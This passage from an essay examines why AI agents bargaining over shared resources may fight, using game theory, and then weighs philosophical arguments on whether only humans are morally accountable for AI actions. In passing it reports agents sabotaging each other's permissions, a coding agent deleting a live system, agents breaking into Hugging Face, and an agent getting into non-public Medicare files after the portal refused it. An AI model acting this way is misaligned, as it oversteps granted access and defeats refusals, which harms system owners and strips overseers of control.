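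Agents can also be wrong about whether their goals conflict. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) describes two self-driving cars that approach a narrowing road at the same moment. Each wants to proceed without a collision, but neither can be sure of doing so unless they agree on who yields. The researchers represent each car by its goals, possible actions and beliefs, which may be false, and compare those beliefs with the facts. If the cars have missed a joint solution, the conflict exists only in their beliefs, and telling each other what they know may end it. If no joint solution exists, one of the cars has to revise a goal or a human has to take over. The turf wars over the Python software were partly conflicts of belief.

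### Promises that agents cannot keep, and goods they cannot divide

Complete information does not help agents settle if a deal will not hold. Suppose the dock is worth 10 units a year for three years. A and B are evenly matched today, so a fight now would give each of them half of the 30 units, minus the 1 unit each loses by fighting, which leaves 14. In a year, B's owner will install a better model, and from then on B would win four fifths of whatever is left.

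B can offer A all ten units of the first year. But after the upgrade, A would get only a fifth of the remaining 20 units by fighting, or 3 after losses from fighting, and B would have no reason to give it more. A can get at most 13 units by waiting, so it fights now for 14. An even split in all three years would give each of them 15. Both would prefer that, but B cannot commit to keeping the split once it is stronger. Fearon explains preventive wars by a rising power's inability to make credible promises, rather than by its rise as such. AI agents may run into this problem often, because their owners can replace the model behind them at any time.

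Fearon finds indivisible goods the least convincing of the three causes. Most disputes cover several issues, so a side that loses on one can gain on another or take a payment. If something cannot be shared, the parties can take turns or draw lots. He argues that when states treat an issue as indivisible, the reason is usually their domestic politics rather than the issue itself. Similarly, an AI agent may treat an issue as indivisible because its principal has forbidden it to compromise.

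Drawing lots also requires commitment. Suppose A and a strong B toss a coin for all ten hours of dock time. Before the toss, it is worth 5 to each, more than the 4 they would get by fighting. But the loser gets nothing from the toss and can still fight for 4, so the toss prevents a fight only if something binds the loser to the result.

Hammond and colleagues discuss another cause of conflict that has more to do with values. There may be several reasonable deals, and each agent may insist on a different one. In the case where the speed-minded agent really does have an alternative worth 5, the agents should adopt the fast plan under Nash's rule. But an agent that thinks the fairest plan is the one with the highest total rating will demand the middle plan, which totals 13.5 against the fast plan's 13.0. Each agent can defend the rule that favours it. Even if they know everything about each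 other and can keep any promise, they may leave the dock idle because they disagree about what is fair.

### Whether more capable agents would settle

Some people expect advanced AIs to avoid fights altogether. If both sides can predict how a fight would end, they can divide what is at stake to match the predicted outcome and avoid the losses from fighting. Software agents may also be able to prove claims that humans can only assert, by letting others inspect their code.

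The textbook illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1. The outcome can change if each agent instead submits a program to choose for it, and the programs can read each other's code before choosing. Suppose both agents submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Each agent then gets 3. An agent that switched to a different program would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

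In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), Di Giovanni and Clifton object that earlier work on such programs assumed complete information and so neglected the inefficiencies private information causes. They extend that work to agents that can reveal private information on the condition that the other side does not use it against them.

The dispute over ten hours of dock time shows why the condition matters. Suppose a strong B proves its strength by opening its code to A. A then offers 4 hours, which leaves B no better off than if it had fought. B may be worse off if the inspection has exposed a weakness. But suppose A first commits to giving 5 hours to any B that proves it is strong. A strong B then gains an hour by opening its code, and A can infer that a B that refuses is weak. Nobody fights, and A averages 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4 hours, more than the 7 it got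 from gambling.

A more radical option is for agents to merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs to two corporations that want to cooperate. If the corporations trade, they must pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when one knows more than the other. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the expense of getting people inside a firm to pursue its owners' aims. Dai suggests merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could build a third AI to pursue both their goals.

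At the dock, a merged agent that counts both agents' ratings equally has a safety weight of 0.5. It picks the middle plan, which it rates at 6.75, over the fast plan at 6.5 and the slow plan at 6.0. More generally, if it gives a share *λ* to the safety-minded agent's ratings and the rest to the other's, its safety weight is 0.3 + 0.4*λ*. It picks the middle plan if *λ* is between about 0.36 and 0.92, the fast plan below that range and the slow plan above it. The agents therefore have to bargain over *λ* instead of over plans. Merging solves the problem of broken promises because the two agents no longer act separately, but it doesn't prevent bluffing beforehand, which may be even more advantageous when the deal is permanent.

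Clifton and his colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk argue against this optimism in *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) and two companion posts. They call a conflict costly if there is another outcome that all the agents involved would have preferred. They accept that agents able to make binding commitments and disclose private information could avoid many such conflicts. But agents may become able to fight before they can do these things. Early on, adopting a new tool for cooperation may be risky for whoever does it first, and checking another agent's code may take more computing power than anyone has.

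Verification seems to me the hardest of these problems, because a copy of an agent's code is of little use without proof that the agent is running it. An inspector also cannot read a current model's goals directly, because they are spread across the numbers of a neural network, which researchers can only partly interpret. Current agents cannot merge in Dai's sense, which would require extracting two sets of goals and combining them at an agreed rate.

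The Center on Long-Term Risk also considers conflict that does not leave the agents worse off by their own standards, for example because they are spiteful. Suppose A and a strong B each count every hour the other gets as half an hour lost. Each then demands at least 4.67 hours instead of 4, and the range of splits both would accept shrinks from two hours to two thirds of an hour. If each counts the other's gain fully as its own loss, the range disappears. Code inspection would not help in that case, since it would only confirm that both prefer to fight.

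The room for a settlement also disappears if agents ignore the costs of fighting because others bear them. Fearon sets aside wars that benefit leaders while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice. AI agents could easily be in the same position as those leaders. When one agent floods another's server, their owners pay the bills, and an agent instructed only to win has no reason to take those bills into account.

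An agent that faithfully tries to do what its overseers want would at least care about the losses conflict causes. Clifton and his colleagues argue that this is not enough to prevent conflict. The agent might misunderstand how much its overseers would concede to avoid a fight, or the overseers might have committed to a design that leaves the agent unable to make credible promises. Either could lead to a conflict that none of the humans involved would endorse on reflection.

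The optimists are probably right that ideal agents, which can verify each other's code and keep any promise, could settle their conflicts. Clifton and his colleagues have the better argument about the years before such agents exist. Nobody has shown that tools for settling disputes will be developed before tools for escalating them. Hammond and colleagues add that bargaining over private information fails because of incentives rather than a lack of skill, so general progress in AI may not fix it.

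### Threats, speed and selection

Better tools for making commitments could also make some conflicts worse. Hammond and colleagues list commitment among seven risk factors for systems of many agents, because a device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. A ransomware gang earns more if victims trust that paying will restore their files. In the dispute over dock time, an agent that irrevocably commits to taking at least 6 hours may get them, but if both agents do so before either learns of the other's commitment, they will fight. Each agent has a reason to commit early, when it knows least, because it fears being second.

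A commitment is most credible when nobody can cancel it, but this also makes a mistaken commitment dangerous. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to guarantee a nuclear launch even if Soviet leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it would have left little chance to call off the attack.

Another risk factor is what Hammond and colleagues call destabilising dynamics, in which agents react to one another and the effects can run out of control faster than humans can step in. On 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, amid a surge of automated trading. Later studies concluded that the trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not start it. Agents that retaliate within milliseconds could likewise escalate a minor dispute before their principals hear of it. Trading stopped temporarily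 during the crash, and Hammond and colleagues suggest similar enforced pauses in interactions between AI agents.

Selection could also favour the more aggressive agents. If users keep the agents that get them the best deals and drop the others, the remaining agents will tend to be those that concede least, even if nobody designed them that way.

### What experiments with negotiating agents have found

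Anthropic's two marketplaces from 2026 show more about how agents divide gains than about when talks break down. In both, agents running on a stronger model got better results for their principals, and in *Project Deal* people with weaker agents thought their deals were about as fair as people with stronger agents did. These results suggest that a weak agent's principal may lose out without any conflict. They provide little evidence about conflict with serious consequences, because the stakes were books and small sums of money, and refusing a deal did little harm.

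Researchers have found more breakdowns when agents share a resource that can run out. In GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, language-model agents decide together how much to fish from a lake, graze on a common pasture or pollute. An agent benefits immediately from taking more, but if all of them take too much, the resource collapses and everyone loses. The best of 15 models avoided collapse in only 54% of runs. Earlier work on simpler agents found a typical failure in which one agent takes too much, the others respond by taking more, and the resource runs out. In another 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had AI agents run eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated in some form, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available.

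Both studies used models that are now about two years old, so the 54% is a poor guide to what current agents would do. But newer models have the same incentive to take more than their share, and a better strategist might see it more clearly. Agreeing on a shared limit and enforcing it, for example through penalties, would change that incentive directly.

### Giving all agents the same values

Giving every agent the same values would not necessarily prevent conflict, because agents with the same values can still compete. Hammond and colleagues distinguish symmetric goals, as when two players each want a prize that only one can win, from identical goals, as when a team wins or loses together. Symmetric goals are enough for conflict. Two copies of one model have identical weights, but if each is told to get its own principal the best deal, they will still compete for the only copy of a novel.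 Similarly, A and B fought over dock time 40% of the time, and that calculation didn't require them to have different values, only for each to want more hours for its own side.

The clash disappears if both agents share an impartial goal, such as the highest total benefit to both principals. A then gains nothing by making a low offer, because every hour it saves is an hour B loses, and B gains nothing by bluffing. Somewhat less than full impartiality may be enough. Suppose A values each hour B gets as *k* hours of its own. If A offers 1, B gets 2.2 hours' worth on average (1 if weak, and 4 from fighting if strong), so the offer is worth 7 + 2.2*k* to A. Offering 4 is worth 6 + 4*k*, so A prefers it once *k* exceeds about 0.56.

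Avoiding conflict this way leaves A's principal with an average of 6 hours instead of 7, while a weak B gets 4 hours instead of 1. A company might accept that if its rivals' agents were equally generous. Otherwise, it has a strong reason to switch to an agent that bargains harder. The proposal therefore needs nearly everyone to take part, and somebody to check that they do. Any mistake in the shared values would also affect every agent at once.

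Impartial agents could still fail to coordinate. The two driving models that pulled to opposite sides of the road were both trying to let the emergency vehicle through. If two agents each pick at random between two equally good plans, they will choose different plans half the time. Talking usually solves this, because one agent can announce what it will do and the others can follow, and agents with the same goal have no reason to lie. It fails when there is no time to talk or when the agents do not realise that they need to coordinate.

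Copies of the same model might also cooperate even without shared values. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy, an agent can reason that the other will probably choose as it does, so cooperating will bring it a payoff of 3 and cheating only 1. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one agent's choice does not cause the other's. If AI agents do reason this way, two copies serving rival principals might settle where two different models would fight. The argument weakens as the agents become less alike, and even copies of one model may reason differently after months of separate instructions and memories.

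## The view that only humans can be held morally accountable

On this view, people must answer for whatever an AI agent does, and the agent itself can never be held accountable. Supporters of this view can accept that an agent compares plans, predicts their effects, explains its choices fluently and can cause harm. But they see moral accountability as a relation between parties who can make demands on each other, and they don't think an AI agent can be such a party. They think companies and governments can be, because people decide and speak for them.

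### Resentment and the authority to demand

In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that if someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you resent it only if they did it out of contempt. Resentment is one of the reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another.

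Strawson noticed that people give up resentment for two kinds of reason. Sometimes the act has an excuse, for example that the person slipped. People then stop resenting the act, but they would resent it if the person did it again on purpose. In other cases the person is not a suitable target for resentment at all, like a small child or someone with a severe psychosis. People then take what Strawson called the objective attitude. They think about how to manage, treat or train the person, and may feel fear or pity, but they don't reproach the person or expect an apology.

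If only humans can be morally accountable, the objective attitude is the right one towards every AI agent. People may retrain an agent, restrict it or shut it down, but resenting it would be a mistake. However, Strawson thought that the reactive attitudes belong to human nature and need no outside justification, so if people came to resent AI agents as readily as they resent each other, his essay would give little reason to call them mistaken.

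Stephen Darwall's 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint* offers a reason for this view. Suppose a forklift stops with its wheel on a worker's foot (Darwall's own example is a person standing on someone's foot). The worker can point out that she is in pain, which gives anyone who can move the forklift a reason to do so. She can also demand that the driver get off her foot. Her demand gives the driver a different kind of reason, which depends on her authority to make the demand. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason.

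Her demand presupposes that the driver can recognise this authority and move because she is entitled to insist. If he moved only because he feared her, he would be yielding to force. Darwall also thinks that anyone who can accept such demands has the standing to make them. The driver may in turn insist that the worker not hit him with a wrench, and she has to respect that for the same reason he had to move.

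Now suppose the driver is an AI agent that chooses plans by a weighted sum of safety and speed. It backs off the worker's foot because her injury lowers the safety score, and it would do the same if she were unconscious and demanded nothing. Its designers could add a weight for complying with demands, but a sufficiently urgent delivery would still outweigh hers. A human driver who reasoned like that would not have understood that she was entitled to insist. Current language models do not calculate an explicit sum, so this does not prove that they cannot recognise a demand, but it does suggest that giving people's safety a high weight is not enough for an agent to recognise one.

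Darwall was not writing about machines. Three arguments try to show that AI agents cannot meet his condition or one like it.

### The argument from commitment

The computer scientist Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, builds on the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom, who compares conversation to a game in which the players keep score of one another's commitments. Someone who says that the dock will be free at noon takes on a commitment. Others may rely on it, ask for reasons and trust the speaker less if the dock turns out to be full. The argument can be set out as follows:

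1. A party is accountable for its words only if it has undertaken a commitment, so that others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlement to make such claims.
2. People judge an AI system's words as if it had undertaken a commitment, but only the people keep score, and the consequences fall on those who endorsed or deployed the system.
3. Therefore those people are accountable for the words, and the AI system is not.

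Fenoglio holds that greater capability would not change this. A better model writes more persuasive sentences, which makes it easier to forget that people are accountable for them. He accepts evidence that some models can describe their own tendencies, but denies that a reliable report amounts to a commitment. A fuel gauge also gives reliable reports, but people don't think it has broken a promise when it fails.

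Fenoglio applies the same reasoning to agents that talk to each other. If two agents agree on a time for the dock and no human reads the exchange, trucks may still move because of it, but he doesn't count it as communication until a human takes it up. Removing people from one step only postpones the moment when somebody interprets and judges what the agents did.

The second premise describes current practice fairly well, since people usually take complaints about an agent to the company that runs it. However, the conclusion depends heavily on that practice. Fenoglio treats commitment as a position within a community rather than an ability, so no test of a system's abilities can show that it has made a commitment or that it never could. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems this position. A marketplace, for example, might record each agent's broken promises, consider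 its reasons and bar it from trading. He could reply that the marketplace's human founders would still be the ones keeping track of commitments. But people are born into practices that others founded, and they can still make commitments.

The argument gives a good reason to say that AI agents are not accountable for their promises now, but no reason against changing the practice so that they would be. To rule out that change, defenders of the human-only view need an argument about what AI agents are.

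### The argument from reciprocity

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, offer an argument based on the work of the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who compares a duty to a law. One person can hold another to French law only if it applies to that other person, and anyone who invokes a law as a reason for someone else must accept its authority too. In their example, a business owner asks a bank employee to judge her loan application on merit. For this to be more than a personal preference, she must accept that he could demand the same of her if their roles were reversed.

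1. Two parties can have duties to each other only if the same moral law binds both, so each must be able to take the other's role.
2. To exchange roles they must share certain basic qualities. They must justify their actions by moral norms, and they must be vulnerable in the way humans are, for example to death and insecurity.
3. AI systems lack these qualities.
4. Therefore AI systems and humans cannot have moral duties to each other.

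Brand and Nannini think no technical advance will alter this, because an AI would at most replicate human reasoning superficially.

The requirement of role reversal has the advantage of explaining why an agent gains no legitimate claim on a rival by threatening to shut it down. The agent would not accept the same claim from the rival if the rival were stronger.

The second premise is the weak point. Brand and Nannini first say that a moral law binds any rational being, whatever its role, but then narrow this to beings that share "the basic quality of being a human being". The loan example doesn't support the narrower claim. A bank employee has to understand what merit is and why applicants are entitled to fair treatment, but it is hard to see why he has to be mortal. If an ageless rational being from another planet took the job, applicants could surely hold it to the same standard.

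Vulnerability matters more for the applicant. If the bank turns the owner down unfairly, she may lose her business. If the bank turned down an AI system that applied on nobody's behalf, it is unclear that anyone would be worse off. Perhaps a being with nothing at stake cannot make demands of its own, and so cannot take part in the exchange Darwall describes. This is a better argument, but it depends on whether AI systems have interests, not on whether they are human.

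Children and animals are a further difficulty, because people have duties to them even though they cannot take the adult's role. Brand and Nannini acknowledge in a footnote that Korsgaard treats children and animals as marginal cases, but reply that AI is different because it replaces fully rational adults in positions of authority. That is a fair reason to expect more of an AI that decides on loans than of a child. But a baby has claims on others without having any duties, so a lack of reciprocity does not show that nobody owes AI systems anything. At most, the argument shows that AI systems are not moral agents, and those who would admit them to the moral community reply that membership does not require moral agency.

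### The argument from suffering

Philosophers of mind sometimes imagine zombies, creatures that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. In *Moral Zombies*, published in 2021, Carissa Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. She argues that it could not, and that algorithms are in the same position. Her point about understanding combines with a familiar point about guilt:

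1. A being deserves blame only if it can understand the wrong it did, and it cannot understand what it means to hurt someone unless it has felt pain itself.
2. Blame and punishment also call for a response from the wrongdoer, such as guilt, that only a being with feelings can have.
3. AI systems feel nothing.
4. Therefore blame and punishment have no fitting object in an AI system.

Véliz argues that an algorithm feels nothing, so its values are only items on a list, perhaps each with a number for its importance. In her view, a being that cannot feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. A loading-dock agent with a safety weight of 0.7 would therefore care no more about the workers than one with a weight of 0.3, because neither can care about them.

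Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, connect suffering with punishment in a more practical way. Public agencies use rewards and penalties to control how officials behave. These work partly because people can suffer. Officials don't want to spend part of a limited life in prison, and they value their rank and the security it gives their families. But as Schmitz and Bryson note, a bureaucracy needs its officials to respond to penalties, and their capacity to suffer matters only because it helps make them respond.

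The argument that punishment requires suffering depends on the purpose of the penalty. If the purpose is to change conduct, suffering may not be necessary, since developers can retrain a system that feels nothing. Experiments would have to show whether a penalty reliably changes an agent's conduct. If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, suffering seems essential, so cutting the computing budget of an agent that feels nothing would not punish it.

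The other premises are also open to doubt. Psychopaths feel pain but little or no guilt, and courts convict them, though philosophers disagree about whether they deserve blame. If they do, deserving blame does not require the capacity for guilt, although Véliz's point about pain still stands. Current AI systems plausibly feel nothing, but no accepted test could confirm this. If a future system could suffer, the argument would no longer exclude it. The argument supports the claim that only beings with feelings can deserve blame, not that only humans can.

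Another argument for the human-only view does not depend on whether AI is conscious. In *Beyond Personhood*, Jessica Dai (2024) uses three conditions for moral responsibility that Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed in a book on whether organised groups can be responsible. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai allows that a language model might make moral judgments, but doubts that it has the needed control over many kinds of harm. This objection is weaker against today's agents, which can often carry out the option they judge best, or stop, than it was against the chatbots of 2024, which mostly produced text for others to act on.

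### Blaming the machine

There is also a practical argument for holding only humans accountable. If a machine can be blamed, companies and public agencies have an incentive to shift blame onto it. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears this way an "ethics sink". They argue that such sinks result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution around it. An agency can keep clear lines of human accountability and make sure its staff can verify that the system works. They argue that choosing a design that lets responsibility disappear is negligent.

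In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) trace part of the problem to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a human prompt at each step, whereas Kant used it for the capacity to give oneself a moral law. A company that blames a failure on its system's "autonomous behaviour" can shift from the first meaning to the second and draw attention away from the people who trained the system and set its permissions.

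Air Canada tried something similar when it denied responsibility for its chatbot's advice. A tribunal rejected the defence and awarded the passenger 812 Canadian dollars. The ruling suggests that courts can recognise this defence as an excuse, but Medsker and Virmani point out that the circumstances were unusually favourable, with one identifiable victim, a simple cause and a competent tribunal.

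In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro set out to fix a defect in a live system by deleting and rebuilding it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad. According to Medsker and Virmani, the engineer had no way to interrupt the agent. They call the engineer's position a "moral crumple zone", the researcher M. C. Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for an automated system much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

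The Amazon case complicates the practical argument, because the company did point to a human. Human accountability is fair only if it falls on people who could have prevented the harm, and those are often the people who set the permissions rather than those who were on duty. The people held accountable also need to understand what they approved. Brand and Nannini observe that a bank employee who approves an opaque AI recommendation can give only one reason for it, that the AI recommended it.

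The practical argument also leaves open whether AI agents can be accountable. It shows only that treating them as if they were may be dangerous. In principle, people could hold both an agent and its company accountable, as the law often does with employees and employers. But an employee who is unfairly blamed can protest and bring evidence against the employer. It would be much easier for a company to scapegoat an AI agent that it trains and controls.

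### When no human seems to deserve the blame

The most serious objection to the human-only view is that sometimes no human deserves the blame. In 2004, Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". He argued that people are responsible for a machine only to the extent that they can predict and control it. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its manufacturer and operator may both have too little control to be responsible for what it does.

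In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not have predicted the decision, and the officer who sent it did not order the bombing. Sparrow also rules out blaming the weapon, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it. This leaves nobody to hold responsible, and he concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons in war. The argument from suffering helps to create this gap in responsibility because it excludes the weapon, which made the decision.

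In 2016, John Danaher described a related "retribution gap". When someone is harmed, people want to find a culprit who deserves punishment. A robot is not a fitting target, and its makers may have done nothing bad enough to deserve the punishment people want. Danaher warned that people might then punish scapegoats.

One reply is that people can be held accountable for deciding to release an unpredictable system, just as someone who keeps a tiger can be held accountable for a bite without having known whom it would bite. Fenoglio makes a similar point about July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The agents acted too fast for their human monitors, but people had set the objective, the permissions and the boundary, and human institutions answered for the breach. He concludes that people can lose control of a system in real time and still be accountable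 for it.

This reply becomes stronger as incidents accumulate. A developer may honestly say that nobody foresaw the first failure of a given kind, but that excuse is no longer credible after several similar failures.

But even a good reply leaves some blame unaccounted for. A soldier who deliberately bombed surrendering troops would be guilty of a war crime. If an autonomous weapon does it, the officer who deployed it may be guilty only of recklessness, so nobody deserves as much blame as the act would normally carry. Defenders of the human-only view should accept this, since people lose only the satisfaction of full retribution. They can still demand an explanation, compensation and better safeguards, none of which requires a culprit who intended the harm.

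### The Medicare case

In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research public medical spending in Australia. The agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It did so in the early hours of 19 June, eastern Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages. The portal had refused the agent some information, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer, if you like". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

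Accountability begins with reporting the incident. OpenAI's security staff had documented it by 12 August, but the company did not inform Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and agency staff did not notice the message for almost 36 hours. Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September. He said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that Australia had expressed its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Although Albanese spoke of the agent as if it had a will of its own, he complained to the head of the company.

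The debate followed on 6 October, at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but conceded that it should have spoken up much sooner. He also agreed that without the company's email the breach "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Those holding OpenAI to account had therefore relied on the company to tell them about the breach.

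The chair of the committee, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and Albanese had already said much the same. The remedies so far are mostly measures to prevent a repeat. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, monitor the training of new models more closely and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from its rapid review. It plans to make AI companies report breaches and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties, with a bill due in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

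The reporting duty is not yet law, and the recommendation behind it is weaker than the announcement. The recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. The government has also not released the review's findings, so the public cannot compare the remedies with them.

OpenAI will probably face no sanction for the breach itself. Australia's federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, reposted on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

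The government also had to account for its own conduct. On 23 November, at a senator's request, it tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. They showed that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Information Age also reports that Services Australia's security chief had planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

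All this fits the human-only view, since people gave and judged the account, and no official asked the agent to explain itself. But the criticism of OpenAI focused on the delay, which was a human decision. The company said its models had taken actions it did not intend, and no individual has had to take the blame for the break-in. This resembles the gap that Matthias described. The government is considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which could narrow that gap by making companies answer for inadequate precautions even when nobody intended the harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

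The breach was also an easy test in some respects. The harm was minor, a large company admitted the breach, and a parliament had the interest and authority to question the company. A smaller company that said nothing might never have had to answer for a similar breach.

### Two agents in dispute

If only humans can be morally accountable, a dispute between two AI agents is a dispute between their principals. Suppose one company's agent promises to leave the dock free from noon, and the other company sends six trucks, which find it full. The second company can demand an explanation from the first, but the agent owes it nothing. The first company will probably check the agent's records, and it may ask the agent why it broke the promise and use the answer as evidence in its own account. If the agent writes that it is sorry, the company still has to decide whether to apologise and whether to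 pay for the wasted trips.

Several people may share responsibility on one side of a conflict. Medsker and Virmani hold developers responsible for an agent's training objectives and original permissions, and hold the organisations that deploy it responsible for its permissions and oversight in use. If the first company told its agent to win by any means, it has to answer for the broken promise. If the agent broke the promise because of how its developer had trained it, the company still has to answer to its neighbour but can then demand an account from the developer.

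On this view, the agents in the turf wars over the Python software did not wrong one another when they cut off each other's permissions, because Anthropic ran them all. Anthropic had a fault to fix, but the agents' admissions of bad behaviour did not make amends for any moral wrong. If the agents had belonged to rival companies, the same sabotage would have given each company a claim against the others.

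## The view that AI agents can belong to a moral community

The human-only view leaves AI agents out of moral disputes. Railton, whose 2022 Uehiro lectures at Oxford were on ethics and AI, would include them. He grants that today's AI systems are not conscious, persons or full moral agents. But he thinks they could join a moral social contract, under which they would have obligations to people and to one another, and people would have obligations to them.

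### Allies that respond to harm and fairness

Railton calls such agents allies. An ally's mind can be very different from a human's, as long as the agent notices morally relevant features of a situation and acts on them appropriately. For Railton, these features are harm, benefit, fairness and respect, and the agent must weigh them without favouring itself. It must also respond to them independently of orders and penalties. A delivery robot that slows down near children only when an inspector is watching does not meet this condition, because it is responding to the inspector.

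Railton thinks a system could learn to respond to harm and unfairness much as a chess program learns to respond to the features of a position that decide games. A program that learns from the rules and from games against itself does this better than any human, even though it does not understand chess or know that it has an opponent.

Railton acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which is that chess has a much clearer criterion of success than social life, where no score shows whether a driver treated a pedestrian fairly. He therefore looks to infants, who acquire moral competence over thousands of hours of watching and interacting. They seem to start with certain motives rather than a moral code. They cooperate with strangers by default, contribute to groups without keeping exact accounts and care how others fare. As a direction for research, Railton proposes building as many of these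 motives as possible into artificial agents, so that if one fails in an unfamiliar situation, another may take over.

### Hobbes at an intersection

In an interview about the lectures, Devolder and Railton discuss what concern for others could mean in a machine that feels nothing. Railton answers that one agent can show concern for another without emotion by giving some weight to the other's value function, the scale on which the other agent ranks outcomes.

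Suppose two self-driving cars reach an intersection at the same time. Each wants to go first and avoid a collision, but if both insist on going first, they block each other. Railton treats this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a car that cares only about its own payoff insists. The same is true if the cars know they will meet ten times. Each expects the other to insist in the tenth round, because there are no later rounds in which they could cooperate. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

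Railton finds a way out in the work of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who set out "laws of nature" for people with no government over them. Four of them apply to the cars:

- Seek peace where there is hope of it, and use force only where there is none. A car gives way before it knows what the other will do.
- Give nobody who does you a free kindness a reason to regret it. The other car clears the intersection quickly and gives way when its turn comes.
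- Accommodate yourself to others, and claim no right that you would deny them. A car does not claim priority over a pedestrian just because it is a car.
- Pardon those who repent, and look to future good rather than past wrong. After another driver has cut in, a car remains willing to give way.

Railton calls agents that follow these laws reasonable, as opposed to merely rational and self-interested. Giving way first is a sacrifice, which makes it a more credible signal than a promise. The two cars may never meet again, so the reward usually has to come from other cars giving way in turn. Busy intersections in Vietnam work like this, with motorbikes, cars and pedestrians weaving past one another without lanes or traffic lights. Cars could also rate one another, as drivers and passengers do on ride-hailing apps, and report ratings that did not match a car's behaviour.

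Railton's reading of Hobbes is more optimistic about cooperation than the usual one. Hobbes is best known for arguing that people need a sovereign to enforce their agreements, and he warned that without one, whoever keeps his side first betrays himself to his enemy. Railton replies that people could never have set up a sovereign unless they had already cooperated without one. That may explain how governments begin, but a car that keeps giving way still has no protection from one that never will.

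### What regard achieves in a public-goods game

The risk of exploitation grows when many agents share a resource. The Devolder and Railton interview uses the example of a fleet of automated fishing boats. If each boat values only its own catch, the fleet overfishes, as human fleets do. Railton says the boats can learn to fish sustainably if each also gives some weight to how the others fare.

A public-goods game shows how much weight this takes. Four agents each have 1 unit, which they can keep or contribute. The game doubles all contributions and divides the result equally among the four agents, whether or not they contributed.

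An agent that contributes its unit gets 0.5 back, so it ends up 0.5 worse off whatever the others do. A selfish agent therefore keeps its unit. But the contribution also brings each of the other three agents 0.5, or 1.5 in all. If an agent gives others' gains a weight of *k* relative to its own, contributing is worth

*−0.5 + 1.5k*

to it. This is zero when *k* is 1/3, so an agent with a weight of at least 1/3 contributes (at exactly 1/3 the two options tie).

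In a game with *n* agents that multiplies contributions by *m*, where *m* is smaller than *n*, the threshold is

*k = (n − m) / (m(n − 1))*

In a public goods game where contributions are multiplied and shared equally, an agent will contribute if it gives each other agent's gains enough weight relative to its own. With 100 agents and doubled contributions, the weight needed is about 0.49, and it stays below 0.5 however many agents join. With four agents and tripled contributions, it is 1/9. Agents can therefore sustain cooperation while caring much more about their own gains than about anyone else's.

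| Agents that contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each withholder ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

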